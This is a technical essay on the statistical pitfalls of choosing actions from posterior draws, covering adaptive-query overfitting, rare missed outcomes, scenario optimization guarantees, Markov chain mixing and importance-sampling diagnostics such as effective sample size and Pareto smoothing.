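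Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, reduced the number of draws needed to about √k/ε + 1/ε², which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their method divides the draws into blocks. It answers each query with a weighted average over the first block, plus noise, and checks the answer against the second block. If the two disagree, it adjusts the weights in both. It checks the second block against a third in the same way, and so on up to a last block whose weights never change. The limit on the number of corrections falls by a factor of four from one block to the next, so very little information about the draws in the last block reaches the search.

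For a million queries and ε = 0.05, the formulas give these rough numbers, without constants and, except in the first row, without logarithmic factors:

| Queries and method | Growth in the number of draws | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, plain averages | ln k/ε² | 5,500 |
| Adaptive, plain averages | k/ε² | 400 million |
| Adaptive, noise added | √k/ε² | 400,000 |
| Adaptive, blocks that check one another | √k/ε + 1/ε² | 20,000 |

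Because the number of draws needed for k adaptive queries grows in proportion to √k, n draws can support roughly n² queries. Bassily and colleagues report a result of Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive queries, even to within 1/3. If θ has a limited number of possible values, slower methods can answer exponentially many queries, but their running time grows in proportion to that number of values.

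### Answers without randomness

Plain averages and median-of-means give deterministic answers once the draws are fixed. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that no deterministic method can do as well as added noise against a search with unlimited computing power. For any deterministic method with n draws, some search forces an error above 0.1 within about n log n yes-or-no queries, with probability at least 90 percent. The paper's first version, from July 2026, required either a source of random numbers available to both the method and the search or an extremely large set of possible values of θ. A revised version, with a proof obtained using ChatGPT, removes the shared source and needs about 2 to the power n² log n possible values.

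The search behind the theorem simulates the method on every possible set of draws and keeps a list of the sets that would have produced the answers so far. It then uses a sequence of bets in which the first pays at no value of θ, each later bet pays at one more value, and the last pays at every value. Accurate answers must rise from near 0 to near 1 along this sequence.

Suppose for now that the method has access only to the utilities at its own draws. Adding one value of θ to a bet then changes the answer only for sets that contain that value, and few sets do. The search separately handles any values that most of the remaining sets share. Somewhere in the middle of the sequence, different sets on the list must therefore give different answers. The search makes that query, and any accurate answer eliminates a constant fraction of the list. After about n log n such queries, the search has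 identified the draws and can bet on them. The rest of the proof extends this to methods with access to the whole utility function, by filling in the function's values elsewhere with random bits.

The theorem's assumptions limit its practical relevance. It requires a search that can simulate the method on every possible set of draws, which no real search could do, and a different search for each method. Cohen and colleagues show that, if pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic method can still answer about n² queries from any efficient search. The method extracts a few random bits from the draws and stretches them into as much noise as it needs. Against a search with unlimited computation, a method with b private random bits fails after about n log n + b queries, so answering n² queries takes roughly n² random bits.

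### Buying new draws

A decision-maker with a posterior can usually run the sampler again, whereas in ordinary data analysis, collecting more data, such as patients or survey responses, can be slow or impossible. Using fresh draws for every query restores the pointwise guarantee. With 3,500 new draws for each of a million queries, all the errors are within 0.05 with 95 percent probability, but this requires 3.5 billion draws in total.

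A search needs fewer batches if it uses earlier estimates only occasionally. The majority-vote search has two rounds, so it needs only two batches, one for the first 1,000 queries and one for the vote. Liu and colleagues built a tool that takes the code of an analysis and computes an upper bound on its number of rounds. In their experiments, splitting the data worked best for 400 queries followed by one that combined the answers, while adding noise worked best for a chain of 400 queries that each used earlier answers.

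Dwork and colleagues also have a method for searches whose rounds are not known in advance. It answers queries from one batch, compares each answer with a protected reserve of draws, and moves to a new batch only when the two disagree, so the number of batches depends on how often the search overfits.

Fresh draws can guide a search well even when every estimate is poor. Stochastic gradient descent takes many small steps, using one new draw at each to estimate which direction improves the objective. Livni (2023), in *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, considers convex problems, where this method gets within ε of the best value with about 1/ε² draws. That is the best possible rate, and it relies on the estimates being unbiased, not accurate. Livni proves that giving an arbitrary search accurate directions at 1/ε² steps would take at least on the order of 1/ε³ draws. When gradient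 descent reuses the same draws at every step, its estimated direction can be biased as early as the second step, as one constructed problem shows.

Draws from a Markov chain are correlated, which weakens the protection that added noise provides. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, show that noise-adding methods may then handle only about n adaptive queries instead of n², even if each query would be about as accurate as with independent draws when fixed in advance. Their example is extreme because a sample of n values contains only about √n distinct ones, each repeated about √n times. A chain whose correlations fade within a few steps is much closer to independent sampling, but the n² guarantee does not automatically extend to it.

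### When a real search resembles the worst case

For years, machine learning researchers have compared models on the same test sets, often adjusting the models in response to the scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers who built new test sets for the standard image collections ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST found little or no overfitting from this reuse. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the contest they examined on the competition website Kaggle, but Dwork and colleagues report that final evaluations there often reveal a lot of it.

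Even deliberate attacks can have modest effects. Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet's 50,000 test images gained about 3 percentage points of accuracy with 5,000 queries. If every image had two equally likely labels, the simple majority vote would gain about 10 points with the same number of queries. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and Feldman and colleagues show that more labels make overfitting harder.

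Ordinary searches may also be less sensitive to the answers than a worst-case search. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) models the searcher's knowledge as a system that evolves as answers arrive, and obtains bounds between those for a fixed list of questions and those for the worst case. Its models include gradient descent in several settings.

A program that maximizes estimated expected utility is probably closer to the worst case than a community of researchers. It can evaluate thousands of combinations on one set of draws and keep every small improvement, which is roughly what the majority vote does. Livni's results suggest that an unfavorable distribution can make even plain gradient descent overfit. The proofs of the n² limit, however, rely on the search encrypting its queries so that the method can read the utilities only at its own draws, as Cohen and colleagues explain.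 This is less realistic, because a decision-maker who runs both the sampler and the search has no reason to encrypt the queries and can also use the formula for the posterior density.

The risk also depends on which actions are available. The majority vote works only if actions can be combined freely. If the only actions are bets on whether θ is below some threshold, a uniform bound covers them all, whatever order the search tries them in. The risk is much greater when an action has about as many adjustable parameters as there are draws, as in the example with d normal numbers.

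Overfitting is also worst when the actions hardly differ in true value, because the estimates reflect mostly noise. Suppose the coins in the first example were weighted so that each of the 1,000 actions had a true expected utility of 0.1 or −0.1. The standard error would still be about 0.032, so nearly all the sign flips would be correct. The majority vote would have a true expected utility above 0.99, and its estimate would be about right.

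## Rare outcomes that the draws have missed

In the previous section, long searches went wrong by fitting the noise in the draws. A decision-maker who compares only a few actions can also choose badly if an action's utility depends on an outcome so rare that no draw contains it. If a region of θ has posterior probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For p = 0.001, 1,000 draws miss the region 37 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 3,000 draws.

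### Twenty risky actions

Suppose each of 20 risky actions gains 1 unless θ lies in that action's bad region, in which case it loses 1,000. The regions do not overlap, and each has posterior probability 0.001. Every risky action then has a true expected utility of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001. A safe action gains 0.5 whatever θ is.

With 1,000 draws, the estimate for a risky action depends only on how many of them fall in its bad region:

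| Draws in the bad region | Probability | Estimated expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −1.002 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | −2.003 or lower |

The probability-weighted average of these estimates is −0.001, so each estimate is unbiased, and someone who picked a risky action at random would see the right value on average. But a maximizer picks an action with an estimate of 1 if there is one. In a typical run, about seven of the 20 risky actions have that estimate, and the chance that none does is about one in 10,000. The maximizer therefore almost always chooses a risky action, overestimates its value by 1.001 and has a regret of 0.501.

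An analyst cannot detect the problem from the draws. When they miss an action's bad region, the action's utility is 1 at every draw, so the standard error computed from the run is zero, although the correct value is about 1. The estimate also does not depend on the size of the missed loss. If the risky actions lost 100,000 in their bad regions, the maximizer would make the same choice, with a regret of 99.5.

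Evaluating the chosen action on fresh draws removes the selection bias but only partly solves this problem. A second batch of 1,000 draws also has a 37 percent chance of missing the region, and the estimate is then 1 again.

### Hitting a region and weighing it

With K bad regions of probability p, the union bound puts the chance of missing at least one at no more than Ke^(−pn). The draws therefore hit every region with probability at least 1 − δ if

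n ≥ ln(K/δ) / p.

For the 20 regions and δ = 0.05, this is about 6,000 draws. A million regions of the same probability, which would have to overlap, need only 16,800. The number of draws depends much more on how rare the regions are than on how many there are, since 20 regions of probability one in a million need six million draws.

Even when every region receives at least one draw, some may receive too few. With 6,000 draws, each region receives six on average, but if one receives only two, the estimate for its action is 0.67, and the maximizer chooses that action over the safe one.

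| Number of draws | Chance of missing at least one region | Chance of choosing a risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 64% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 30,000 | negligible | 2% |

The earlier formula for bounded utilities would require about 54 million draws to keep all 20 errors within 0.25, because the number it requires grows with the square of the utilities' range, 1,001 here. If the loss becomes ten times larger and its probability ten times smaller, the number of draws needed to choose well grows only about tenfold, but it still grows without limit as the loss becomes rarer and larger.

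### Requiring a constraint to hold at every draw

A decision-maker can also try to rule out a disaster instead of treating it as one term in an average. The scenario approach, common in control engineering, does this for decisions x that consist of d adjustable numbers. A decision x is acceptable when the unknown quantity is θ if it satisfies the constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0. The decision-maker takes n independent draws of θ and finds the lowest-cost x that satisfies the constraint at every draw. Both the cost and the constraint are convex in x.

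The violation probability, V, is the posterior probability that x breaks the constraint. If x is fixed before sampling and satisfies the constraint at all 1,000 draws, V is below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The scenario solution, however, depends on the draws, and the optimization pushes it to the limits they impose.

A short argument bounds the average of V for this solution. Call a draw a support draw if removing its constraint would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. Now take n + 1 draws, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the other n. If the solution violates the constraint at the draw set aside, putting that draw back changes the solution, so it is one of the at most d support draws of the full set. The chance of having picked one of these is at most d/(n + 1), and therefore

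E[V] ≤ d/(n + 1).

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the whole distribution of V. For any posterior,

P(V > ε) ≤ the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n draws. The right side is the probability that fewer than d of n independent draws fall in a region of probability ε. For d = 1, it reduces to the missed-region formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ.

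The bound is exact for fully supported problems, which always have exactly d support draws. In that case V follows a Beta(d, n − d + 1) distribution. To prove this, Campi and Garatti first consider the violation probability V₀ of the solution based on only d draws. When there are m draws in all, a given group of d supports the solution if the other m − d satisfy the constraint at the solution that the group determines. This has probability E[(1 − V₀)ᵐ⁻ᵈ]. Exactly one of the C(m, d) groups supports the solution, so

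C(m, d) × E[(1 − V₀)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Only one distribution on [0, 1] satisfies all these equations, and it has P(V₀ ≤ α) = αᵈ. Adding the condition that the other n − d draws satisfy the constraint gives the Beta distribution.

Suppose d = 100 and n = 1,000, and the problem is fully supported. Then V has mean 100/1,001, or about 0.1, and lies between 0.08 and 0.12 in about 95 percent of runs. The decision is acceptable at all 1,000 draws but fails on about a tenth of the posterior, which is more than 30 times the limit for a decision fixed in advance.

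By Campi and Garatti's bound, about 2,660 draws keep V below 0.05 with 99.9 percent confidence when d = 100. A simpler sufficient condition, which Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use for a model of a Boeing 747 and other systems, is

n ≥ (2/ε) [ln(1/β) + d],

where β is the allowed probability that V exceeds ε. It gives 4,280 draws in the same case, and about 214,000 if V has to stay below 0.001. The formula resembles the one for hitting K regions, with the number of variables d in place of ln K.

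Counting all d variables can be far too cautious. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives an example in which x must lie within a sphere of random radius, so only the draw with the smallest radius supports the solution, whatever d is. The radius is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and a radius of 1.35 would be small enough to keep V at 0.05. With d = 100, the example uses 2,230 draws, but the smallest radius averages −0.46, which leaves no acceptable decision. The paper's method counts only the support draws that actually occur, which lets it discard 17 draws. This raises the average smallest radius to 0.58 while keeping V below 0.05 with 99.9 percent confidence.

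### What the scenario guarantee covers

The scenario guarantee covers only one decision, which depends on the draws. It is therefore neither pointwise, since a pointwise guarantee does not cover a decision that depends on the draws, nor uniform. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) points out that the guarantee does not extend to other decisions that satisfy the constraint at every draw. An engineer who adjusts the solution afterwards may lose the guarantee, even if the new decision also satisfies the constraint at every draw.

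The limit of d support draws relies on convexity. For other problems, *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) gives bounds that depend on the compression size, roughly the number of draws needed to reproduce the decision. For a list of K actions, the union bound is simpler. The chance that any action with V above ε passes all n draws is at most K(1 − ε)ⁿ.

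Allowing the decision to violate the constraint at some draws weakens the guarantee. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) considers a procedure that repeatedly solves a fully supported problem and discards the current support draws. For this procedure, the mean of V is at most (d + number of discarded draws)/(n + 1). With d = 100 and n = 1,000, discarding 100 draws raises this bound from about 10 to 20 percent, although the decision can violate the constraint at no more than 10 percent of the draws.

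In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) enforce the constraints only on a subset of weighted draws whose total weight reaches a target probability. They optimize the decision against those same draws, so the posterior probability that the constraints hold may be lower than the target.

The guarantee also covers only the probability of a violation, not how much is lost when one occurs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that even a small remaining risk can be undesirable in some safety-critical applications. In the example with 20 risky actions, a violation lowers the payoff by 1,001 from the normal gain, so a risky action is better than the safe one only if its V is below about 0.0005.

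### Scenarios from a Markov chain

All these results assume independent draws. The components of a single draw may depend on one another, so one draw can contain a sequence of correlated disturbances, as in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (2024). Successive steps of a Markov chain don't meet the assumption, because the draws themselves depend on one another.

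In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) use posterior draws from Markov chains to control systems such as a vertical farm. They suggest either keeping only widely spaced steps or running a separate chain for each draw, then assume the results are independent draws from the posterior. They validate a control law by counting violations on a separate set of draws. They acknowledge that there is no rigorous guarantee for the burn-in length.

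Suppose a chain starts from the posterior and, like the computer chain, takes a fresh draw at only 2 steps in 21 on average, repeating its current value at the others. Repeated values add no new constraints, so 20,000 steps provide only about 1,900 distinct scenarios. With d = 100 and a fully supported problem, the mean violation probability is about 5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for 20,000 independent draws. The chain is also more likely than independent draws to miss a region entirely. In 1,000 steps, it misses a region of probability 0.001 about 91 percent of the time.

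More generally, consider a reversible chain with spectral gap 1 − λ that starts from the posterior. The chance that n steps all miss a region of probability p is at most

(1 − p) [1 − p(1 − λ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The redrawing chain attains this bound exactly. Hitting all K regions therefore takes about ln(K/δ)/[p(1 − λ)] steps, which is 63,000 for the 20 bad regions and the gap of 2/21.

Conformal prediction uses past observations to set a threshold that a new one should exceed only with a chosen probability. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that this is a scenario problem with one variable and some discarded draws. In *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, Zheng and Proutiere (2024) prove that, for observations from a Markov chain, the actual probability differs from the chosen one by at most an amount of order √(t ln n/n). Here t is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution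 is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution for every starting point.

For the computer chain, t is 9, so 20,000 steps give a possible discrepancy of about 0.07, ignoring constants, which is too large to help someone limit a risk to 0.001. Keeping only widely spaced steps reduces the bound to order t/(n ln n), or about 0.00005 here. Both bounds grow with the mixing time. Standard methods for dependent data generally multiply the number of observations needed by the mixing time, which *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* calls a major problem when mixing is very slow.

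### Modes that the chain has not visited

Mixing can be extremely slow when the posterior has separate humps, or modes. Suppose that 99 percent of the posterior lies in one hump and 1 percent in another, and that a reversible chain in the large hump crosses to the small one with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step. A run of 20,000 steps that starts in the large hump has only a 0.2 percent chance of visiting the small one. With 20,000 independent draws, the chance of missing the small hump would be about 10⁻⁸⁷.

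The run can look excellent in the other 99.8 percent of cases. If the chain moves quickly within the large hump, the autocorrelations are low and the estimated standard errors are small, because the analyst computes both from steps that never left that hump. The spectral gap would reveal the problem, but the analyst usually does not know the gap. Here it is at most about 10⁻⁵, and the formula above gives about 30 million steps for a 95 percent chance of visiting the small hump.

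Running a separate chain for every draw makes the draws independent, but it does not ensure that they follow the posterior. If 1,000 chains start in the large hump and each runs for 20,000 steps, about two of them end in the small hump, instead of the ten expected under the posterior. If the crossing probability were 10⁻¹⁰, almost certainly none would. Starting the chains at scattered points may place some in the small hump, but their number then depends more on the starting points than on the posterior.

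In *Bayesian Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2021) cite poor mixing, high variance and complicated diagnostics as reasons to avoid Markov chains when a constraint must hold with high posterior probability. They add that sampling can make the set of acceptable decisions non-convex even when the exact set is convex. They recommend variational approximations instead, although these may entirely miss a small hump or a tail of the posterior.

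### Small sets and total variation distance

Bounds on total variation distance do not rule out this kind of error. Once the chain in the example has mixed within the large hump, its distribution is within about 0.01 of the posterior, even if the chain has almost no chance of being in the small hump. A distribution that gives zero probability to one of the 20 bad regions, and is otherwise proportional to the posterior, is only 0.001 from the posterior in total variation. The burn-in rule discussed earlier left a distance of about 0.006 for the computer chain. In a problem with many possible outcomes, a distribution at that distance could leave out six such regions.

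More draws from such a distribution do not correct the error. The earlier bound on bias, the range of the utility times the total variation distance, still holds, but for a risky action it is 1,001 × 0.001, or about 1, which is as large as the expected loss. For a scenario solution, the bound on the violation probability increases by the total variation distance.

Reducing the distance further takes little computation when a chain mixes quickly. The computer chain, for example, needs only about 156 more steps to go from 0.006 to 10⁻⁹. If a chain mixes slowly or at an unknown rate, the analyst may have no useful bound for events this rare.

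### A guarantee in ratios

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2022), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, control a stricter measure of error. Let π be the posterior density and ν the density of the distribution that a sampling method actually draws from. The infinity distance is

the supremum over θ of |log(ν(θ)/π(θ))|.

If this distance between the posterior and ν is at most ε, then ν gives every event with posterior probability p a probability between e^(−ε)p and e^(ε)p. With ε = 0.1, a region with posterior probability 0.001 has a probability between 0.0009 and 0.0011 under ν. The region's contribution to the expected loss is correct to within about 11 percent, however large the loss is. A distribution that gives the region zero probability is at an infinite distance from the posterior.

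Mangoubi and Vishnoi developed the method for differential privacy, which also limits the ratio between probabilities. They show that a small total variation distance is not enough to limit this ratio. In their example, they take the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and move one percent of the probability into an interval of length 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰⁰. The total variation distance is only about 0.01, but the density in that interval is e¹⁰⁰ times too high, and the KL divergence from the new distribution to the uniform one exceeds 1/2.

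Their method starts with a sampler whose total variation distance from the posterior is extremely small, and then:

1. takes a draw from this sampler and adds a small random displacement, uniform over a ball;
2. stretches the result slightly away from the center of the allowed region, so that points near the boundary are not too rare;
3. outputs the new point with probability 1/2 if it lies inside the region, and otherwise starts again.

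After a set number of failed attempts, which is very unlikely, it outputs a uniform draw from a ball inside the region.

The displacement spreads any error over a small ball, so the error cannot concentrate at one point or leave a hole. This works only if the initial error is tiny compared with the probability of such a ball, which shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Suppose θ lies in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, and the slope L of the log density satisfies LR = 10, where R is the radius of a ball that contains the cube. For ε = 0.1, the total variation distance must then be around 10⁻⁴⁷, ignoring constants.

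Such a distance is attainable because the error of a rapidly mixing chain falls geometrically. For a region with m flat faces in d dimensions that contains a ball of radius r, the number of density evaluations for one draw is of order

(m²d³ + m²dL²R²) × [LR + d log((Rd + LRd)/(rε))].

For the cube, this is about 65 million, again ignoring constants. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises it only to about 100 million, because ε appears inside a logarithm. The bound for an earlier method, which moves on a fine grid, grows in proportion to 1/ε², so the same change would multiply it by at least 10,000.

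The guarantee requires a log-concave posterior, meaning that the log of its density is concave, on a bounded convex region. Such a density has only one hump, so the guarantee does not apply to posteriors with separate modes.

Even where the guarantee applies, it covers the distribution of each draw, not the particular draws a decision-maker obtains. With ε = 0.1, a region with posterior probability 0.001 may have a probability as low as 0.000905 under ν. In that case, 1,000 independent draws would miss it 40 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for exact posterior draws. Hitting all 20 bad regions with 95 percent probability could take about 6,600 draws instead of 6,000. At 65 million evaluations per draw, 6,600 draws would require more than 400 billion evaluations, and a maximizer with that many draws would still choose a risky action in most runs.

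## Importance sampling and the checks that overlook missing tails

Draws from the posterior tend to miss an outcome only if it is rare under the posterior. In importance sampling, whether the draws miss an outcome depends on how often the proposal produces it. A well-chosen proposal can make rare outcomes common among the draws, but a proposal with thinner tails than the posterior can make fairly likely outcomes so rare that most runs miss them.

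Suppose the posterior is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the proposal is an exponential distribution with mean 1/3. The weight at θ is e^(−θ)/(3e^(−3θ)) = e^(2θ)/3, which grows without limit. Values above 3 have posterior probability 0.05, but the proposal produces them with probability 0.00012, so 88 percent of runs with 1,000 draws include none of them. Suppose an action gains 1 if θ is at most 3 and loses 30 otherwise. Its true expected utility is −0.54, but the estimate is 1 in those runs.

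In the other runs, the estimate is usually too low. Any draw above 3 has a weight of at least 134, whereas the average weight is 1. A single such draw raises the estimated probability of values above 3 from zero to at least about 12 percent.

The weights have infinite variance when the proposal's mean is one half or less. The central limit theorem also fails under this condition for Roberts and Rosenthal's Markov chain, which uses the same posterior and proposals. For normal distributions in one dimension, a formula from Sanz-Alonso and Wang shows that the weights' variance is infinite if the posterior variance is at least twice the proposal variance.

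### How many draws the weights require

The earlier bound of 4ρ/n on the mean-square error is useless when ρ is infinite and often too loose when ρ is finite. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) bases the number of draws on L, the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal. When the weights w(θ) are scaled to average 1 under the proposal, L is the average of log w(θ) under the posterior.

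Their Theorem 1.1 covers the version of importance sampling that divides by n instead of by the sum of the weights, which requires knowing the posterior's constant. If n = e^(L+t) for some t ≥ 0, the mean absolute error for action a is at most

√E[u(a, θ)²] × {e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w(θ) > L + t/2)},

where E and P refer to the posterior. If instead n = e^(L−t), even the constant function 1 causes trouble. Its estimate is the average weight, which should be 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

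e^(−t/2) + P(log w(θ) ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Theorem 1.2 gives similar results for the usual version. If ε² is the expression in braces above, the error reaches 2ε/(1 − ε) times √E[u(a, θ)²] with probability at most 2ε.

Both theorems are most informative when log w(θ) is concentrated, meaning that under the posterior it varies little compared with L. About e^L draws are then necessary and sufficient, on a logarithmic scale. Such concentration is common when θ has many independent parts, because L grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the standard deviation of log w(θ) grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the proposal is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same distribution for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Here e^L is about 3,700, while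 ρ is about 2.8 million.

The converse part of Theorem 1.2 shows how wrong an estimate can be when n is too small. Let the proposal and posterior be normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 4, respectively. The weight is then e^(4θ−8), L is 8, and e^L is about 3,000. Suppose the decision-maker takes only 55 draws, which is about e⁴, so that t = 4. The posterior probability that log w(θ) is at most L − t/2 = 6, or equivalently that θ is at most 3.5, is 0.31.

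If every draw is at or below 3.5, the estimated probability of this event is 1, regardless of the weights. Only a draw with a weight above e⁶ can prevent this. Since the weights average 1 under the proposal, Markov's inequality implies that each draw has at most an e⁻⁶ chance of such a weight. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 55 draws has such a weight is at most 55 × e⁻⁶, or about 0.14. The estimate is therefore 1 with probability at least 0.86, although the event's true probability is 0.31. Calculated directly, the chance of this error is 0.99.

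In this example, e^L draws, about 3,000, are not enough either. Half of runs that size contain no draw above 3.5, where 69 percent of the posterior lies. The standard deviation of log w(θ) is 4, half of L, so the log weights vary too much for e^L to be more than a rough guide to the number of draws needed.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains why L matters by noting that the KL divergence from any set of n normalized weights to equal weights is at most ln n. In a run that represents the posterior well, this divergence is close to L, so ln n cannot be much smaller than L. For a posterior with mean 3.5 and variance 1, and the same proposal as before, the run needs at least 217 draws by this argument. With fewer draws, there is at least an even chance that either the average weight is more than 0.1 too high or the estimate of L is off by more than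 0.1.

The same argument with total variation distance requires only about 4 draws. At these tolerances it could never require more than 7, because the distance cannot exceed 1.

Sanz-Alonso also uses the chi-square divergence, which equals ρ − 1, to calculate how many draws are needed, and reports about 10⁴. The exact formula for normal distributions gives about 173,000. Sanz-Alonso estimated the divergence from 10⁸ random draws. If those draws came from the proposal, a missing tail would explain the difference. Most of the mean square of the weights comes from values of θ near 7, but even 10⁸ draws from the proposal rarely include one above 6.

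### Checks based on the drawn weights

Analysts usually judge an importance sampling run by its effective sample size,

1 / (w̄₁² + … + w̄ₙ²),

where w̄ᵢ is the weight of draw i divided by the sum of the weights. It equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight, and it estimates n/ρ. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula back to an exact definition, which is n times the variance of an average over n posterior draws, divided by the variance of the importance sampling estimate. That ratio depends on the function whose expectation the analyst wants, but the approximations leading to the formula remove the function. One set of weighted draws can therefore be good for one action and disastrous for another while having a single effective sample size. The exact ratio is zero when the estimate has infinite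 variance, but the formula never gives less than 1.

In the exponential example, n/ρ is zero, yet a run of 1,000 draws typically has an effective sample size of around 200. If the run includes a draw above 3, that draw's large weight usually reduces the effective sample size to below 60. The check therefore gives a better result when the draws miss the important region.

The empirical variance of the estimate has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance ε, there is a number of draws, the same for every posterior and proposal, at which this variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. A small variance therefore cannot be a sound test of accuracy, because importance sampling can need arbitrarily many draws. The theorem's upper bound on the number of draws that makes the variance small is about 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the result is not practical, but the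 problem also appears in ordinary runs. In the coin example, nearly all the drawn weights are close to zero at first, so the estimated standard deviation is small even though the estimate is far from the true value.

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend drawing samples until the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, is below a threshold such as 0.01. This worked well in the coin example, but they give a case where it fails. Suppose the proposal makes a million values of θ equally likely, while the posterior gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A run of 1,000 draws misses that value 99.9 percent of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the largest share is 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000, although half the posterior is missing.

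Neural samplers, networks trained to produce draws from a distribution when only its unnormalized density is available, can also have a high effective sample size while missing most of the distribution. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, considers a distribution with eight separate humps in 16 dimensions and a sampler that reproduces one of them exactly. The effective sample size was between 98 and 99.6 percent of n, although 87 percent of the distribution was missing. Trained networks that reached only two of the humps had values between 91 and 97 percent, with 78 to 87 percent missing. The values are high because the weights are nearly constant wherever these samplers produce draws.

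The missing humps lower the average unnormalized weight, which estimates the normalizing constant multiplied by the share of the distribution that the sampler covers. Comparing this average with an accurate independent estimate of the full constant would therefore reveal them. Xu proves that this comparison cannot detect a sampler that visits every hump but in the wrong proportions, though the effective sample size does fall in that case.

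Xu's check runs an optimizer from many starting points to find the modes, estimates the probability of each from its height and curvature, and compares that estimate with the share of draws that land there. On test problems, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7 percent of the computation needed to train the sampler. It can still miss a mode that the optimizer rarely reaches. Xu also proves that no method can rule out missing probability after a finite number of density evaluations at finite precision, because another mode could always lie far from every point evaluated.

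Other summaries of the weights avoid the second moment, which may be infinite. Sanz-Alonso proposes an effective sample size based on KL divergence. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) uses the average square root of the weights, which has bounded variance even when the tails match poorly. If the posterior's normalizing constant is unknown, this measure also needs draws from the posterior. Both are more stable than the usual formula, but neither includes weights missing from the sample.

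### Extrapolating from the largest weights

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling uses the largest drawn weights to predict how large the missing ones might be. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the largest weights, using either a fifth of the draws or 3√n of them, whichever is fewer.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these weights. If its shape parameter k is positive, the probability of a weight above x falls roughly like x^(−1/k) when x is large. The estimate of k is known as k-hat.
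3. Replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, but let none exceed the largest original weight.

The replacement adds some bias but makes the estimate less erratic. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the method as a Bayesian version of importance sampling, with a prior on the largest weights.

If k is above 1/2, the weights have infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate needs about 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and ten billion for k = 0.9. They advise against trusting the result if k-hat exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀ n when the number of draws n is below about 2,000. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, instead of the four times as many needed under the central limit theorem.

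In the exponential example, the probability of a weight above x is (3x)^(−3/2) for x ≥ 1/3, so k is 2/3. With 1,000 draws, the method fits the Pareto distribution to the 94 largest weights, which typically range from about 1.6 to 40. It then extrapolates to the weights above 134 that most runs miss. The extrapolation works because the weights follow the same power law all the way up. The true k equals the warning threshold for 1,000 draws, so k-hat should be above the threshold in some runs and below it in others.

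Smoothing does not correct the estimate for the action that loses 30 when θ is above 3. If no draw is above 3, the action gains 1 at every draw, so its weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are. Vehtari and colleagues also describe a k-hat for a particular function, fitted to the tails of u(a, θ)w(θ). This k-hat helps when the utility grows more extreme towards the tail. It does not help here, because u(a, θ) is 1 at every draw and the product therefore has the same tail as the weights.

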